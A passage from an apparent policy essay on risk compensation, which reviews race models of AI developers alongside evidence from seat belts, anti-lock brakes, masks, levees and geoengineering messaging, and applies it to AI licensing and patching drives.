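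The model also assumes that the lab weighs real safety against real benefits. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that a company may instead be trying to satisfy regulators, outside assessors or its own staff, and will choose the least burdensome measures that satisfy them. If so, a safeguard that merely looks convincing could lead to a release as easily as one that works, and the company would be taking on more risk because its critics believed in the safeguard, whether or not the company itself did.

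### Developers in a race

Competition gives developers another reason to use safety improvements to pursue more capable systems. In the model behind *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and three co-authors, companies choose between safer systems and better-performing ones. A safety breakthrough lets each company take on a more powerful system, and competition can cancel the entire safety benefit. Risk does fall if a company already performs about as well as it practically can, because it can't turn the extra safety into better performance. Safety research may therefore help most when developers are careless, since they are already close to that limit.

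The app's creators think it highly unlikely in practice that a safety improvement would leave total risk higher than before. In their model, that requires a particular rule for who wins the race and an improvement that works at every level of performance. Trammell's formula assumes the second condition, because doubling S always lets the lab double C at no extra risk. Real safeguards may not work so broadly. A filter trained on today's hacking requests might do little to contain a system twice as capable, and a lab that knew this would have less reason to build the more capable system.

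*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models the same choice for two states racing to use a risky technology. Each can deploy its most powerful version, deploy a weaker one that it understands better, or wait. In one example, losing the race is 30 per cent as bad as a shared disaster. If each use of the most powerful version carries more than about a 20 per cent risk of disaster, both states can refrain from using it. If the risk is below about 17 per cent, both use it at every stage. Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make disaster more likely overall, while cutting it to a very low level would make disaster less likely.

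More hostile states are more dangerous in this model, but safety research is also more likely to help them, because they would deploy the risky version anyway. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share their results until they can reduce the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. Trammell similarly favours work on systems that developers would release regardless. Delaying the results does harm if a rival deploys the dangerous version in the meantime.

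Restrictions can also change how much developers invest in safety. A limit on chip supply, for example, would tend to raise the price of computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who divide the computing power they buy between safety and performance. Increasing the computing power used for safety by 1 per cent improves safety by α per cent, and the same increase for performance improves performance by β per cent. Each 1 per cent gain in performance reduces safety by θ per cent. If the developers are identical, a higher price for computing power makes disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β.

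If computing power improves safety and performance at the same rate, the threshold is 1. Above it, a higher price for computing power slows performance enough to offset the lost safety spending. Below it, the higher price makes disaster more likely because developers cut their safety work too, so the restriction would undermine safety even if no one became complacent.

Subsidies also have mixed effects. Jensen and colleagues find that making computing power cheap enough for one developer can reduce the chance of disaster almost to zero, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can be careful without falling behind, but a moderate subsidy can make disaster more likely. They reached these results by solving the model for many combinations of parameter values rather than proving them in general. The first result is also weaker if developers want more capable systems for reasons other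 than beating their rivals.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed recent estimate of how developers respond to safer systems. In its model, three labs race towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, so each lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In the starting scenario, the labs spend half their computing power on making AI more capable and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

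Suppose that safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive. The labs respond by raising the share of computing power they use for capability research to 61 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 66 per cent. It would have fallen to 63 per cent if they had kept to their old pace. Across several larger improvements, the faster research cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain. Forcing every lab to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety, up from 5 per cent, has a similar result. The labs cut what they offer customers and speed up their research, and the risk ends up at 54 per cent.

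Gan finds that a limit on research that applies to all labs would lower the risk much more. The best limit in the model lowers it to 6 per cent, but allows only 0.06 per cent of computing power for capability research, which is close to a halt. A limit that delays the labs by no more than a year lowers the risk to 47 per cent. If one lab slows to 0.06 per cent on its own, its rivals also slow somewhat, but the risk falls only to 57 per cent. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit the pace of research, not to slow the race.

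### How large the effect might be

In Gan's model, labs cancel about a third of a safety improvement by speeding up, while the lab in Trammell's model speeds up so much that risk ends up higher than before. Much of the difference probably comes from how much each can accelerate. Gan's labs would reach their goal in 18 months at the original pace, and in 14.6 months if they took every chip away from their customers. Trammell's model doesn't limit how much the lab can accelerate unless a limit is added.

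These models show when compensation might outweigh an improvement, but not how large it is. Gan's 75 per cent is a judgement taken from a scenario, and Trammell chose e^(−C/S) because it makes the calculus easy. Measuring compensation in the case of Fable 5 would require knowing what Anthropic would have released in June without its classifiers. Developers may also take years to build on a safety advance, so a study done too soon could miss most of their response.

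Another assumption is that people in a race respond to the level of risk at all. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 online participants played in pairs. Each round, they chose between Safe development and an Unsafe option that was faster and paid more but added to their own risk of losing everything, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Contrary to the preregistered prediction, players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum was 60 per cent as when it was 90. Exploratory analysis suggested that they reacted more to a rival's last move and to falling behind. Making a technology safer is like lowering the maximum risk, so these players showed little sign of risk compensation, although they were risking only their own winnings in a game that lasted about nine rounds.

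## Risk compensation on roads, in sport and in medicine

Researchers have studied risk compensation longest among drivers, and much of the debate goes back to US car safety rules from the mid to late 1960s. These rules required carmakers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual braking systems, stronger windscreens and energy-absorbing steering columns. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20 per cent higher without this equipment. In 1975, Sam Peltzman compared that estimate with the actual number of deaths.

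Peltzman's data ran from 1947 to 1972. According to a literature review by Vrolix (2006), *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, he estimated how the death rate before the rules varied with income, alcohol, speed, the share of young drivers, the cost of accidents and a time trend. He then used those estimates to project the death rate for the years after the rules, and actual deaths were no lower than projected. Fewer people seemed to be dying inside cars, but more pedestrians were dying, and accidents that damaged only property became more common. Peltzman concluded that drivers had offset nearly all of the benefit by driving faster or less carefully.

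Suppose a country has 120 road deaths a year, and new equipment would reduce them to 100 if everyone drove as before. Compensation is partial if deaths end up at 110, full if they stay at 120 and more than full if they rise to 130. Peltzman found full compensation, but his theory predicts only that drivers will trade some of the extra safety for speed or convenience.

The economist David Henderson, who attended the workshop where Peltzman first presented the results, notes at Econlib that Peltzman asked whether the rules had achieved their goal, not whether their benefits exceeded their costs. Drivers value a faster journey, so even full compensation could be rational from their point of view, though not from that of pedestrians.

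Peltzman's result depends heavily on the projection, and other researchers soon challenged it. Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) cited several studies in which seat belts and design standards had substantially reduced deaths inside cars. Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) extended the data to 1981 and accounted for more factors, such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. It found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel the lives saved inside cars. Garbacz's *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (1985) re-estimated the basic model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. But Chirinko and Harper's *Buckle up or slow down?* (1993) found offsetting large enough to matter, though its estimate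 was imprecise.

According to *Give PrEP a chance*, an article on HIV prevention drugs, later work proved Peltzman's results erroneous. That is a fair assessment of his claim of complete offsetting, but two of these re-analyses still found some offsetting. Their differing results also suggest that national death rates can't settle the question, because so much else about American roads was changing at the same time.

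### Seat-belt laws

Laws that make people wear seat belts allow a better test, because American states passed them at different times. Belts don't protect pedestrians and cyclists, so if more of them die after a law takes effect, careless driving is a likely reason.

In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), Cohen and Einav used data on belt use and deaths in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. In a simple comparison, more people died in cars where belt use was higher, but this may be because people buckle up when the roads are dangerous. Cohen and Einav therefore looked at changes within each state, and used the timing and type of its belt law to isolate the increase in belt use that the law had caused. They found that a 10 per cent increase in belt use reduced deaths inside cars by about 1.3 per cent and had no statistically significant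 effect on deaths outside them. They think that failing to account for people's response to danger probably explains why some earlier studies, including Garbacz's later papers, had appeared to support Peltzman.

Cohen and Einav estimated that raising national belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, below the government's figure of 5,536. Compensation could explain some of the gap, but so could the fact that cautious people are more likely to obey a new belt law and probably have fewer crashes in which a belt could save them.

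*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) replicated these results and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9 per cent. Most estimates for people outside cars showed no effect, but in three of the four versions of the analysis that gave populous states more weight, deaths outside cars rose after states moved to this stricter enforcement.

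Even if those exceptions are right, full compensation is unlikely. In Cohen and Einav's data, about 35,000 people a year died inside cars and 5,000 outside them. A 5 per cent reduction in deaths inside cars would save 1,750 lives a year, so deaths outside would have to rise by 35 per cent to cancel it. Evans and Graham's study of the 50 states, as described by Vrolix, found signs of compensation where enforcement was weaker. Deaths rose by 8.7 per cent among pedestrians, 14.3 per cent among cyclists and 3.4 per cent among motorcyclists. These are serious harms to people who gained nothing from the belts, but the increases are much smaller than 35 per cent.

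### Anti-lock brakes and the idea of a fixed level of risk

The best evidence for full compensation comes from a trial of anti-lock brakes, which stop a car's wheels from locking so that the driver can still steer while braking hard. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports the trial, in which Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to taxis that were identical except that only some had anti-lock brakes.

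Drivers with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference was not statistically significant. They also drove faster, took corners more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and caused more situations in which someone had to swerve or brake to avoid a collision. Because the brakes were assigned at random, reckless drivers choosing better brakes are unlikely to explain the result. But the trial covered only professional drivers in one city, who can fit in more fares by driving faster.

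Aschenbrenner and Biehl were testing risk homeostasis, the theory that people keep returning to a target level of risk. The psychologist Gerald Wilde, who developed it, concluded that in the long run a country's accident rate depends only on how much risk its people accept. In his theory, better brakes would make no lasting difference, but a reward for driving without accidents might, because it could lower the target.

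Wilde's supporters often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at first, but accident rates returned to their old level within a year. Drivers may have been going back to their target risk as the roads began to feel safe again. Or they may have got used to the new side and stopped taking extra care, which doesn't require a fixed target. Critics say Wilde never explained how to measure the target, which makes the theory hard to test. Seat-belt laws still provide evidence against it. Evans and Graham found that deaths inside cars fell by about 8 per cent, roughly what engineers had predicted, and rejected risk homeostasis for that reason.

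Other research on anti-lock brakes is less clear-cut than the Munich trial. According to NHTSA, the US road safety agency, early studies found that an increase in single-car crashes almost completely offset the brakes' benefits. But some of the offset could occur without any change in the driver's behaviour. Vrolix reports a five-state study in which cars with anti-lock brakes were 32 per cent less likely to hit the car ahead on wet roads, but 30 per cent more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less time to react. On dry roads, however, cars with anti-lock brakes were 23 per cent more likely to hit a moving car ahead, which suggests that their drivers were going faster or following more closely.

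Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. Airbags and anti-lock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and the researchers inferred that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. The data give this inference limited support. Only 32 of the 646 accidents in the original sample involved even a possible injury, so the study could easily have missed a reduction in injuries. Airbags also can't prevent collisions, so if they had made people drive more recklessly, collisions should have increased, but Winston and colleagues found no significant increase.

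More recently, Maheshri, Winston and Wu found that AI-based driver-assistance systems reduce accidents by more than half and fatal accidents by nearly two-thirds. Drivers may take more risks when they have these systems, but not nearly enough to cancel the safety benefit.

### Racing drivers and cyclists

Compensation is easier to see in stock-car racing. Pope and Tollison studied NASCAR, the main American series, after it made drivers wear a head and neck restraint. In a 2010 paper quoted by Econlib, they report that the restraint almost completely eliminated serious injuries to drivers, while the number of accidents per race rose. Sobel and Nesbit's 2007 study of NASCAR also found that drivers raced more recklessly as their cars became safer. Serious injuries still fell sharply, even though one would expect racing drivers to compensate more than most people, since a slightly faster lap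 can win a race while driving faster saves a commuter only a few minutes.

Studies disagree about whether bicycle helmets change how people ride, but the evidence that helmets reduce injuries is clearer. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* reviews one study in which helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed and another in which men, but not women, rode faster with a helmet on. It also describes a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies and found that helmets reduced injuries, with limited evidence of any negative effects.

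Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, gave people either a helmet or a baseball cap to wear, telling them it was just a mount for an eye-tracking device. Those with helmets took more risks in laboratory tasks, although the helmet could not protect them from anything in those tasks. If the same thing happened in politics, a successful patching drive might make people less worried about biological weapons or loss of control, which patches do nothing to prevent. But Gamble and Walker suggest unconscious priming as the explanation, and many well-known priming results have failed to replicate.

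Vrolix describes a simulator experiment from the 1990s in which drivers relied on protection they didn't have. They used adaptive cruise control, which kept the car at a set distance from the one ahead but could not detect stationary traffic. Although they had been told about the system's limits beforehand, they braked too late for a stationary queue and hit it more often than drivers without the system. Telling legislators what a patching drive doesn't cover may therefore do less than expected to stop them from relying on it too much.

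### Masks and distance

During the Covid-19 pandemic, some experts worried that people in masks would stop keeping their distance. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* tested this in more than 4,500 encounters on the streets of Paris in 2021. In each encounter, a researcher with or without a mask stopped a pedestrian from a metre away and asked for directions. The pedestrian could then move closer or step back, and a colleague recorded the shortest distance between the two.

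Pedestrians stood 1 to 4 centimetres closer when the researcher wore a mask. They were also 24 to 29 percentage points more likely to think the risk of infection was low, although only a quarter answered that question. In a virtual-reality experiment with 64 people, participants stood 12 to 18 per cent closer to a masked character. Those who didn't think the mask reduced the risk showed no clear change in distance, which suggests the others stood closer because they felt safer.

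Participants also rated the danger at the distances they had chosen, and their ratings were much lower for masked characters. If they had been returning to a fixed level of risk, as Wilde's theory implies, the ratings should have been about the same.

The researchers then calculated whether standing closer could cancel the benefit of the mask. They assumed that a mask only halves the risk of infection. Even for people who already stood unusually close and moved another 15 centimetres closer, the mask still reduced the risk overall. The study did not measure whether people in masks also went to more crowded places, which could affect their risk more than standing a few centimetres closer on the pavement.

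### When people compensate

On balance, the evidence from roads, racing and masks favours partial compensation. Full compensation is possible, most plausibly for anti-lock brakes, but there is little evidence here of more than full compensation. The amount varies considerably between measures, and some of that variation is predictable. Several studies in Vrolix's review found more compensation for equipment that prevents accidents, such as better brakes, than for equipment that makes them less harmful, such as airbags. Drivers can feel better brakes every day but notice nothing from an airbag until a crash.

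In a 2000 lecture, Hedlund set out four conditions that also help predict compensation: visibility, effect, motive and control. According to Vrolix's summary, people are unlikely to compensate if any one is missing. The conditions can also be applied to a voter who hears about a patching drive and to a legislator deciding on an AI licence, although Hedlund did not have these cases in mind.

Patches are nearly invisible, so a voter will probably learn about the patching drive from a headline, which may look much the same whether or not the patches work. A legislator gets briefings and can ask at a hearing how many flaws are still open, so she is more likely than a voter to notice the drive, but also more likely to judge it correctly.

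The voter will hardly feel the effect either, because a failed attack on her hospital doesn't change her day. She might worry less, if she was worried before. The legislator may notice fewer complaints from constituents and less pressure to act on AI. Vrolix also cites a hypothesis that people relax most about dangers they had already adjusted to. For example, drivers who slowed down for a narrow road speed up when it is widened. Likewise, a senator who favoured AI licences because of cyberattacks has support to withdraw, but a voter who has never thought about licences does not.

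The motives of drivers, voters and legislators differ even more. A driver who speeds up gets home sooner, but a voter gains almost nothing by dropping her support for AI licensing, unless she already dislikes regulation or wants the products it would delay. A legislator has more to gain, because a licensing bill takes up her time and may bring her into conflict with the companies that would need licences. A campaign to patch software gives her a respectable reason to drop the bill.

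Hedlund uses "control" to mean how free people are to change what they do. A voter can change her opinion whenever she likes, but this will almost never change the law. A legislator might decide a close vote, but her party may pressure her to vote a certain way.

Legislators are therefore more likely than voters to notice the drive, feel its effect and have a motive for relaxing, although voters are freer to change their minds. A survey that found no compensation among the public would not rule it out in the Senate. But Hedlund's conditions mainly help identify cases where compensation is unlikely, and they don't indicate how large it will be when all four are met.

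The studies of drivers cannot fill that gap either. A driver chooses a speed and suffers much of the harm if she chooses badly, and a near miss may teach her to slow down. A voter holds an opinion about a risk she shares with the whole country. If she overestimates how much a patching drive helps, she is in no more danger than a neighbour who judged it correctly, and she may never find out that she was wrong. She might therefore compensate more than a driver, because nothing corrects her mistake, or less, because she has so little to gain from changing her mind.

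## Levees, flood insurance and voters' neglect of preparedness

Flood protection resembles AI policy more closely than driving does, because governments build the defences and other people decide what to put behind them. According to a pamphlet from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which builds many American levees, the geographer Gilbert White's 1942 dissertation demonstrated that flood control works can increase damage by drawing people onto land they wrongly believe is safe. The University of Chicago published the dissertation in 1945.

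A levee, usually an earth embankment along a river, stops the small floods that used to come every few years. People then forget about floods and build houses and factories on the protected land. Eventually a flood is too big for the levee, or the levee breaks, and the water destroys more than it would have before. This is now called the levee effect. Tobin wrote *The Levee Love Affair* (1995) after about 70 per cent of levees in the upper Midwest failed in the summer of 1993. His definition of the effect includes residents who stop preparing for floods as well as those who build. Pielke quotes this definition in *Nine Fallacies of Floods* (1999) and repeats Tobin's observation that nobody had yet studied the effect comprehensively.

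A hypothetical town shows how much new building it takes to cancel a levee's benefit. The town has $100 million of buildings on a flood plain. In an average century, nine small floods each do $10 million of damage and one large flood does $30 million, for an average of $1.2 million a year. A levee that stops only the small floods makes flooding ten times rarer, but it cuts average annual damage only to a quarter of that amount because the most damaging flood still gets through.

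| Situation | Floods per century | Buildings at risk | Damage in the large flood | Average damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 10 | $100m | $30m | $1.2m |
| Levee, no new building | 1 | $100m | $30m | $0.3m |
| Levee, half as much again | 1 | $150m | $45m | $0.45m |
| Levee, four times as much | 1 | $400m | $120m | $1.2m |
| Levee, five times as much | 1 | $500m | $150m | $1.5m |

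Because each building faces a quarter of the old risk, average damage returns to its old level only if the total value of the buildings quadruples. Even then, the town hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Every extra $100 million of buildings adds $0.3 million a year to flood damage, so building there is rational if the site is worth at least $0.3 million a year more to its occupants than a safe one. But if disaster relief pays two-thirds of the losses, it creates moral hazard in the strict sense, because owners will build for an advantage of only $0.1 million a year and leave taxpayers to cover the rest.

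The levee also concentrates the losses in a single flood. A town that loses $10 million every decade or so can plan for it. With four times the buildings behind the levee, it loses $120 million at once, more than everything on the flood plain was worth before the levee was built.

### How memory fades in the models

Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2013), in *Socio-hydrology*, simulated 2,000 years of an imaginary settlement, WetTown, which grows faster the closer it is to its river. A flood destroys a share of WetTown equal to 1 − e^(−(W + 0.5H)/(0.01D)), where W is the height of the water above the banks, H is the height of the levee and D is the distance from the river to the middle of town, all in metres. The formula includes 0.5H because levees confine the river, which raises flood levels.

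A 5-metre flood destroys 22 per cent of an unprotected town 2,000 metres away and 39 per cent of one 1,000 metres away. If the nearer town has a 4-metre levee, the same flood overtops it and destroys 50 per cent of the town. Some of the levee effect is therefore hydraulic and doesn't depend on how safe people feel.

Awareness of floods rises sharply after each one and then fades by about 5 per cent a year, halving roughly every 14 years. When the next flood comes, a town that floods every ten years still has 61 per cent of its awareness, compared with less than 1 per cent for a town that floods every hundred years. As awareness fades, people in WetTown gradually settle closer to the river again.

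If levees are cheap, WetTown builds them after its first flood. It then avoids most small floods but suffers rare catastrophes. If levees are too expensive to build, every high water floods the town, but each flood does less damage. Which town ends up richer depends on how well the levees last. If they lose half their height in 200 years, the town with cheap levees grows least, but if they lose only about 5 per cent, it grows most.

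In the WetTown model, raising the levee halves the psychological shock of a flood. Because the model assumes this complacency, it can't show that real people become complacent. Di Baldassarre and colleagues call the model an "educated hypothesis". To support the assumption about memory, they cite interviews with 400 people in flood-prone areas. Ninety per cent gave past floods as the main reason they were aware of the risk, and 5 per cent mentioned official information. They also point to Occhiobello, on the river Po in Italy, where the levees and the population grew together until a levee failed in 1951. The flood interrupted the town's growth, higher levees followed, and growth resumed.

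More recent simulations suggest that the levee effect varies too much for a single figure to describe it. Bhaduri, Pollack and colleagues (2025) found in *Uncertainty in Household Behavior Drives Large Variation* that its size in a realistic coastal setting depended heavily on household behavior, including risk aversion. In a simplified setting, population growth and the chance of levee failure mattered more.

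### What happens behind real levees

*A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) compared American land that gained a levee with land that had none, before and after the levees were built. New levees raised the rate of house building by more than 50 per cent. The effect lasted for decades but weakened over time.

A 50 per cent higher rate of building raises the total number of buildings by much less than 50 per cent. If a town would otherwise grow by 1 per cent a year, growing by 1.5 per cent instead would leave it with 16 per cent more buildings after 30 years than it would otherwise have had, which is far too few to cancel the benefit of the levee in the table. Georgic and Klaiber likewise conclude that development may partly offset the gain from further levees.

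The calculation is less reassuring for a flood plain that starts out nearly empty. In Natomas, near Sacramento, a levee was built around largely undeveloped land, and developers then put up billions of dollars of buildings behind it. The flood researcher Nicholas Pinter called it a "field-of-dreams levee" in an interview with UC Davis. He thinks levees make sense when they protect people and buildings that are concentrated, valuable and already there.

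Ouazad and Kahn (2025), in *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, studied the levees that followed the Flood Control Act of 1936, which protect about 5 per cent of US land. They tracked city neighbourhoods from 1940 to 2010. House prices behind the levees rose relative to other neighbourhoods in the same county, by about 15 per cent by 1960 and by about 9 per cent later. In most comparisons near the edge of a protected area, the protected side became denser. In a broader comparison, protected areas gained people and homes for about four decades but had fewer of both by 2000. Where there is little room to build, people may bid up the price of protected homes without putting many more houses at risk.

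In *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023) used about 70 years of land-use records to study urban growth behind thousands of American levees. After the levees were built, growth behind them sped up more than it did in the surrounding counties, though in some counties it slowed instead. The effect also appears to have reversed over time, which Ding and colleagues attribute to regulation.

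*When risk reduction backfires* (Fusinato, Kobiyama and Madruga de Brito, 2026) reviewed 56 case studies and classed 39 as conclusive evidence of the levee effect or of the wider tendency for protection to encourage risky development. Only three found that the effect was absent or had been mitigated. Researchers probably choose places where they already suspect the effect, so these counts may overstate how common it is. Fusinato and colleagues add that 24 of the studies looked only at how much people had built or how many had moved in. Towns grow for many reasons, so growth behind a levee doesn't prove that anyone felt falsely safe.

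National figures also show that building on flood plains isn't inevitable. Since 2000, American developers have built fewer homes there than the amount of available land would suggest, according to Route Fifty's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024). The Hill reports that only about a quarter of communities expanded onto flood plains more than expected, and that about three-quarters of local governments limit such building in some way. These figures cover flood plains in general, so they are weak evidence about levees. The Hill also describes a 2023 study in which places that joined federal programmes to reduce flood risk had more floodplain development than others. Joining might have encouraged building, or places under pressure to build might have been more likely to join.

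### Insurance and the expectation of relief

Most American flood insurance comes from a federal programme. A new levee doesn't lower the price of a policy or remove the requirement to buy one until FEMA, the federal emergency agency, accredits it. Vinnakota and Ziff (2023), in *Levees*, used this delay to separate people's response to the levee from their response to prices. They compared places that had just gained a levee with places that would gain one at least four years later.

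In the three years after a levee's construction, the share of homes with flood insurance fell by 1.6 percentage points from 8 per cent, a drop of one-fifth. The true drop could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 3 points. The estimate includes homes outside the protected area, so the drop among protected households may have been larger. Accreditation of the levee made no clear further difference.

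Dropping flood insurance after a levee is built could be sensible. If the levee removes three-quarters of the expected damage and the premium stays the same, the policy is a worse buy. But the remaining risk comes from large floods, and insurance is best suited to large losses. Vinnakota and Ziff cite research showing that homeowners systematically misunderstood the risk that levees leave behind, which suggests that part of the drop in coverage was excessive risk compensation. Their own data can't show how large that part was.

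Relief after a disaster has a similar effect. A 2018 study by Kousky and colleagues, which Vinnakota and Ziff summarise, found that disaster aid reduced flood insurance coverage in the following years. Vinnakota and Ziff also cite research which found that floods, and even news reports of floods, make people buy more insurance, but only for a short time.

People may also respond to protection that doesn't exist yet. In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a government that would prefer nobody to live on a flood plain and announces that it will never build a levee there. But people know that once enough houses are standing, protecting them will be the government's best option, so they build houses anyway and the government then builds the levee. In Ouazad and Kahn's simulation of a city based on St Louis, three to four times as many people moved onto the flood plain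 when the government could not commit to a long-term plan as when it could.

AI developers could be in the same position as those builders. A company that releases a dangerous capability widely can expect governments to pay for defences afterwards, even if they promised not to, because by then paying will be better than leaving hospitals exposed.

### Whether voters reward preparedness

Defensive investment needs political support, but the best-known study of disaster spending found that voters give preparedness almost none. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal spending with votes in 3,141 US counties at the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief but, on average, not where it had spent more on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of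 preparedness prevents more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total.

They suggest several explanations. Relief mostly goes to individuals as payments, and it makes the news. Preparedness spending mostly funds things that everyone shares, its benefits may not come until another president is in office, and nobody sees the damage it prevents. Voters may also care less about the future than the present.

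*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the idea that voters don't value prevention. In its national surveys, large majorities wanted to spend more on prevention, even if that meant higher taxes or less relief, and respondents rewarded candidates more for prevention than for relief. Support held up when the surveys included arguments for putting relief first. Ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures.

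The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Healy and Malhotra observed votes after spending that most people had probably never heard of, whereas the surveys and ballot measures told people what the money was for. Gilens and colleagues think a lack of information may explain why voters didn't reward the spending. They also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention, so politicians may not bother to publicise their spending on prevention. If lack of information is the reason, a senator who funds hospital cybersecurity could win votes for it, but only if voters learn about it.

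Publicity that exaggerates a defence can weaken support for AI restrictions. Advertising a software patching drive, for example, could raise money for more patches but also make a licensing bill look unnecessary. Voters won't reward the sponsors of a defence they haven't heard of, but they won't treat it as a reason to oppose the bill either.

### AI defences and restrictions as levees

Hardening could act as a levee by stopping the small incidents that lead to regulation. Hedlund's conditions suggest that people won't relax in response to patches they don't notice, but the levee effect can still occur, since people only need to notice that nothing has gone wrong lately. After ten years with few AI-assisted attacks, support for a licence might fade among voters who had never heard of a patching drive.

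The history of the levees shows how an incident can help a law pass. According to Ouazad and Kahn, Congress discussed a flood-control bill in 1935 but did not pass it. In March 1936, severe floods hit the Northeast, including Washington, D.C., and President Roosevelt signed the Flood Control Act that June. The Depression also helped by making public works attractive. However, Gilens and colleagues cite studies in which living through a disaster had no lasting effect on people's attitudes to prevention. A drop in small AI incidents might therefore affect the timing of legislation more than public opinion.

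A restriction on AI can also act like a levee, because the protection it gives can lead people to neglect their own defences. Suppose that a licensing rule keeps capable hacking models away from most criminals, so attacks become rare, and hospitals then connect more equipment to their networks and let their backup procedures lapse. If someone steals a model, or a foreign developer releases an equivalent, the attacks will reach hospitals that are more exposed than before. Kapoor and Narayanan use the image of a breaking dam for a similar failure.

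Flood maps are a closer parallel to AI restrictions than levees are, because they draw a legal line. The Association of State Floodplain Managers' *How the ‘Safe Development Paradox’ Shapes Risky Floodplain Growth* describes research by Sanchez and collaborators in over 2,300 counties. As much as 24 per cent of all US development is within 250 metres of a 100-year flood plain, the area with at least a 1 per cent chance of flooding each year. The researchers argue that marking an area as high-risk encourages building just outside it. A licence required above a certain amount of computing power might likewise make models just below the threshold look safe. But many American towns grew up beside rivers, so a good deal of this development would be there even without flood maps.

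The comparison with floods fails because attackers adapt to defenses. A levee can raise the height of the water, but otherwise a river's floods don't depend on what people have built to stop them. Hackers who fail against a patched hospital try another hospital, another flaw or another AI model. A patching drive that stops nine in ten attacks in its first year may stop far fewer in its third, so legislators who relied on the first year's figure would relax restrictions too much. Engineers can also estimate the size of a 100-year flood from long records of the river, but there are no such records for AI, and its capabilities change every few months.

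Attackers' adaptation also works against complacency. A river behind a levee can look harmless for decades, but attackers keep trying, and a hospital's security staff can see the attempts they block. Publishing counts of blocked attempts would help legislators tell a year with few attacks from one in which the defences stopped many.

AI-assisted attacks may also become more frequent as models improve. In *Debates—Perspectives on socio-hydrology*, Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2015) modelled "technological" societies, which build levees, and "green" societies, which move away from the river. The green societies tended to suffer less when floods became more frequent. The equivalent for a hospital would be to keep its most important machines off the network, or make sure they can run without it. This is much easier than moving a town, and a hospital that has connected too many machines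 can disconnect some of them.

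## Experiments on whether a partial fix weakens support for policy

Experiments can isolate the effect of merely hearing about a defence, which flood records can't do because a new levee also changes land prices and how often the streets flood. Researchers randomly assign some people to read about a partial fix and others to read something else, then compare how strongly the groups support a stricter policy. Most of these experiments have been about the environment.

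The fixes in these experiments resemble AI defences in different ways. Solar geoengineering would limit the damage from greenhouse gases without limiting emissions, much as hardening limits the damage from AI without limiting who has it. Voluntary programmes, in which companies promise to pollute less, are closer to an AI developer's own safety commitments. A patching drive like Project Glasswing resembles both, because it protects likely targets and an AI company runs it by choice.

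### News of geoengineering

In the largest experiment, Merk and Wagner (2022) showed about 340,000 American Facebook users one version each of an advertisement from a large environmental group. They counted how many people "liked" the group's page or signed up for its newsletter, and treated these as small signs of support for climate policy. They reported the experiment in *Presenting Balanced Geoengineering Information Has Little Effect on Mitigation Engagement*.

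In the first campaign, in June 2018, some advertisements asked whether clean technology could help address climate change, and others asked the same about solar geoengineering. The two did about equally well with every audience. Mentioning geoengineering made a clear difference only in a deliberately extreme advertisement that called it an excuse by "Big Oil". Among users interested in the environment, this advertisement got more likes from conservatives (by 0.61 percentage points) and fewer from liberals (by 0.74) than one that attacked the oil industry without mentioning geoengineering. Merk and Wagner attribute the difference to the advertisement that didn't mention geoengineering, which appealed to liberals and put off conservatives. Wagner told Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024) that researchers can get moral hazard or its opposite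 if they "dial up things to 1,000", but that sensible descriptions produce neither.

The results of the 2019 newsletter campaign fit the paper's title less well. Among liberals who saw an advertisement about cutting emissions, 2.06 per cent signed up. The rates for four advertisements about solar geoengineering or removing carbon dioxide from the air were 36 to 57 per cent lower, at 0.89 to 1.32 per cent. Moderates also signed up less often after seeing these four advertisements, while the rate among conservatives did not differ significantly.

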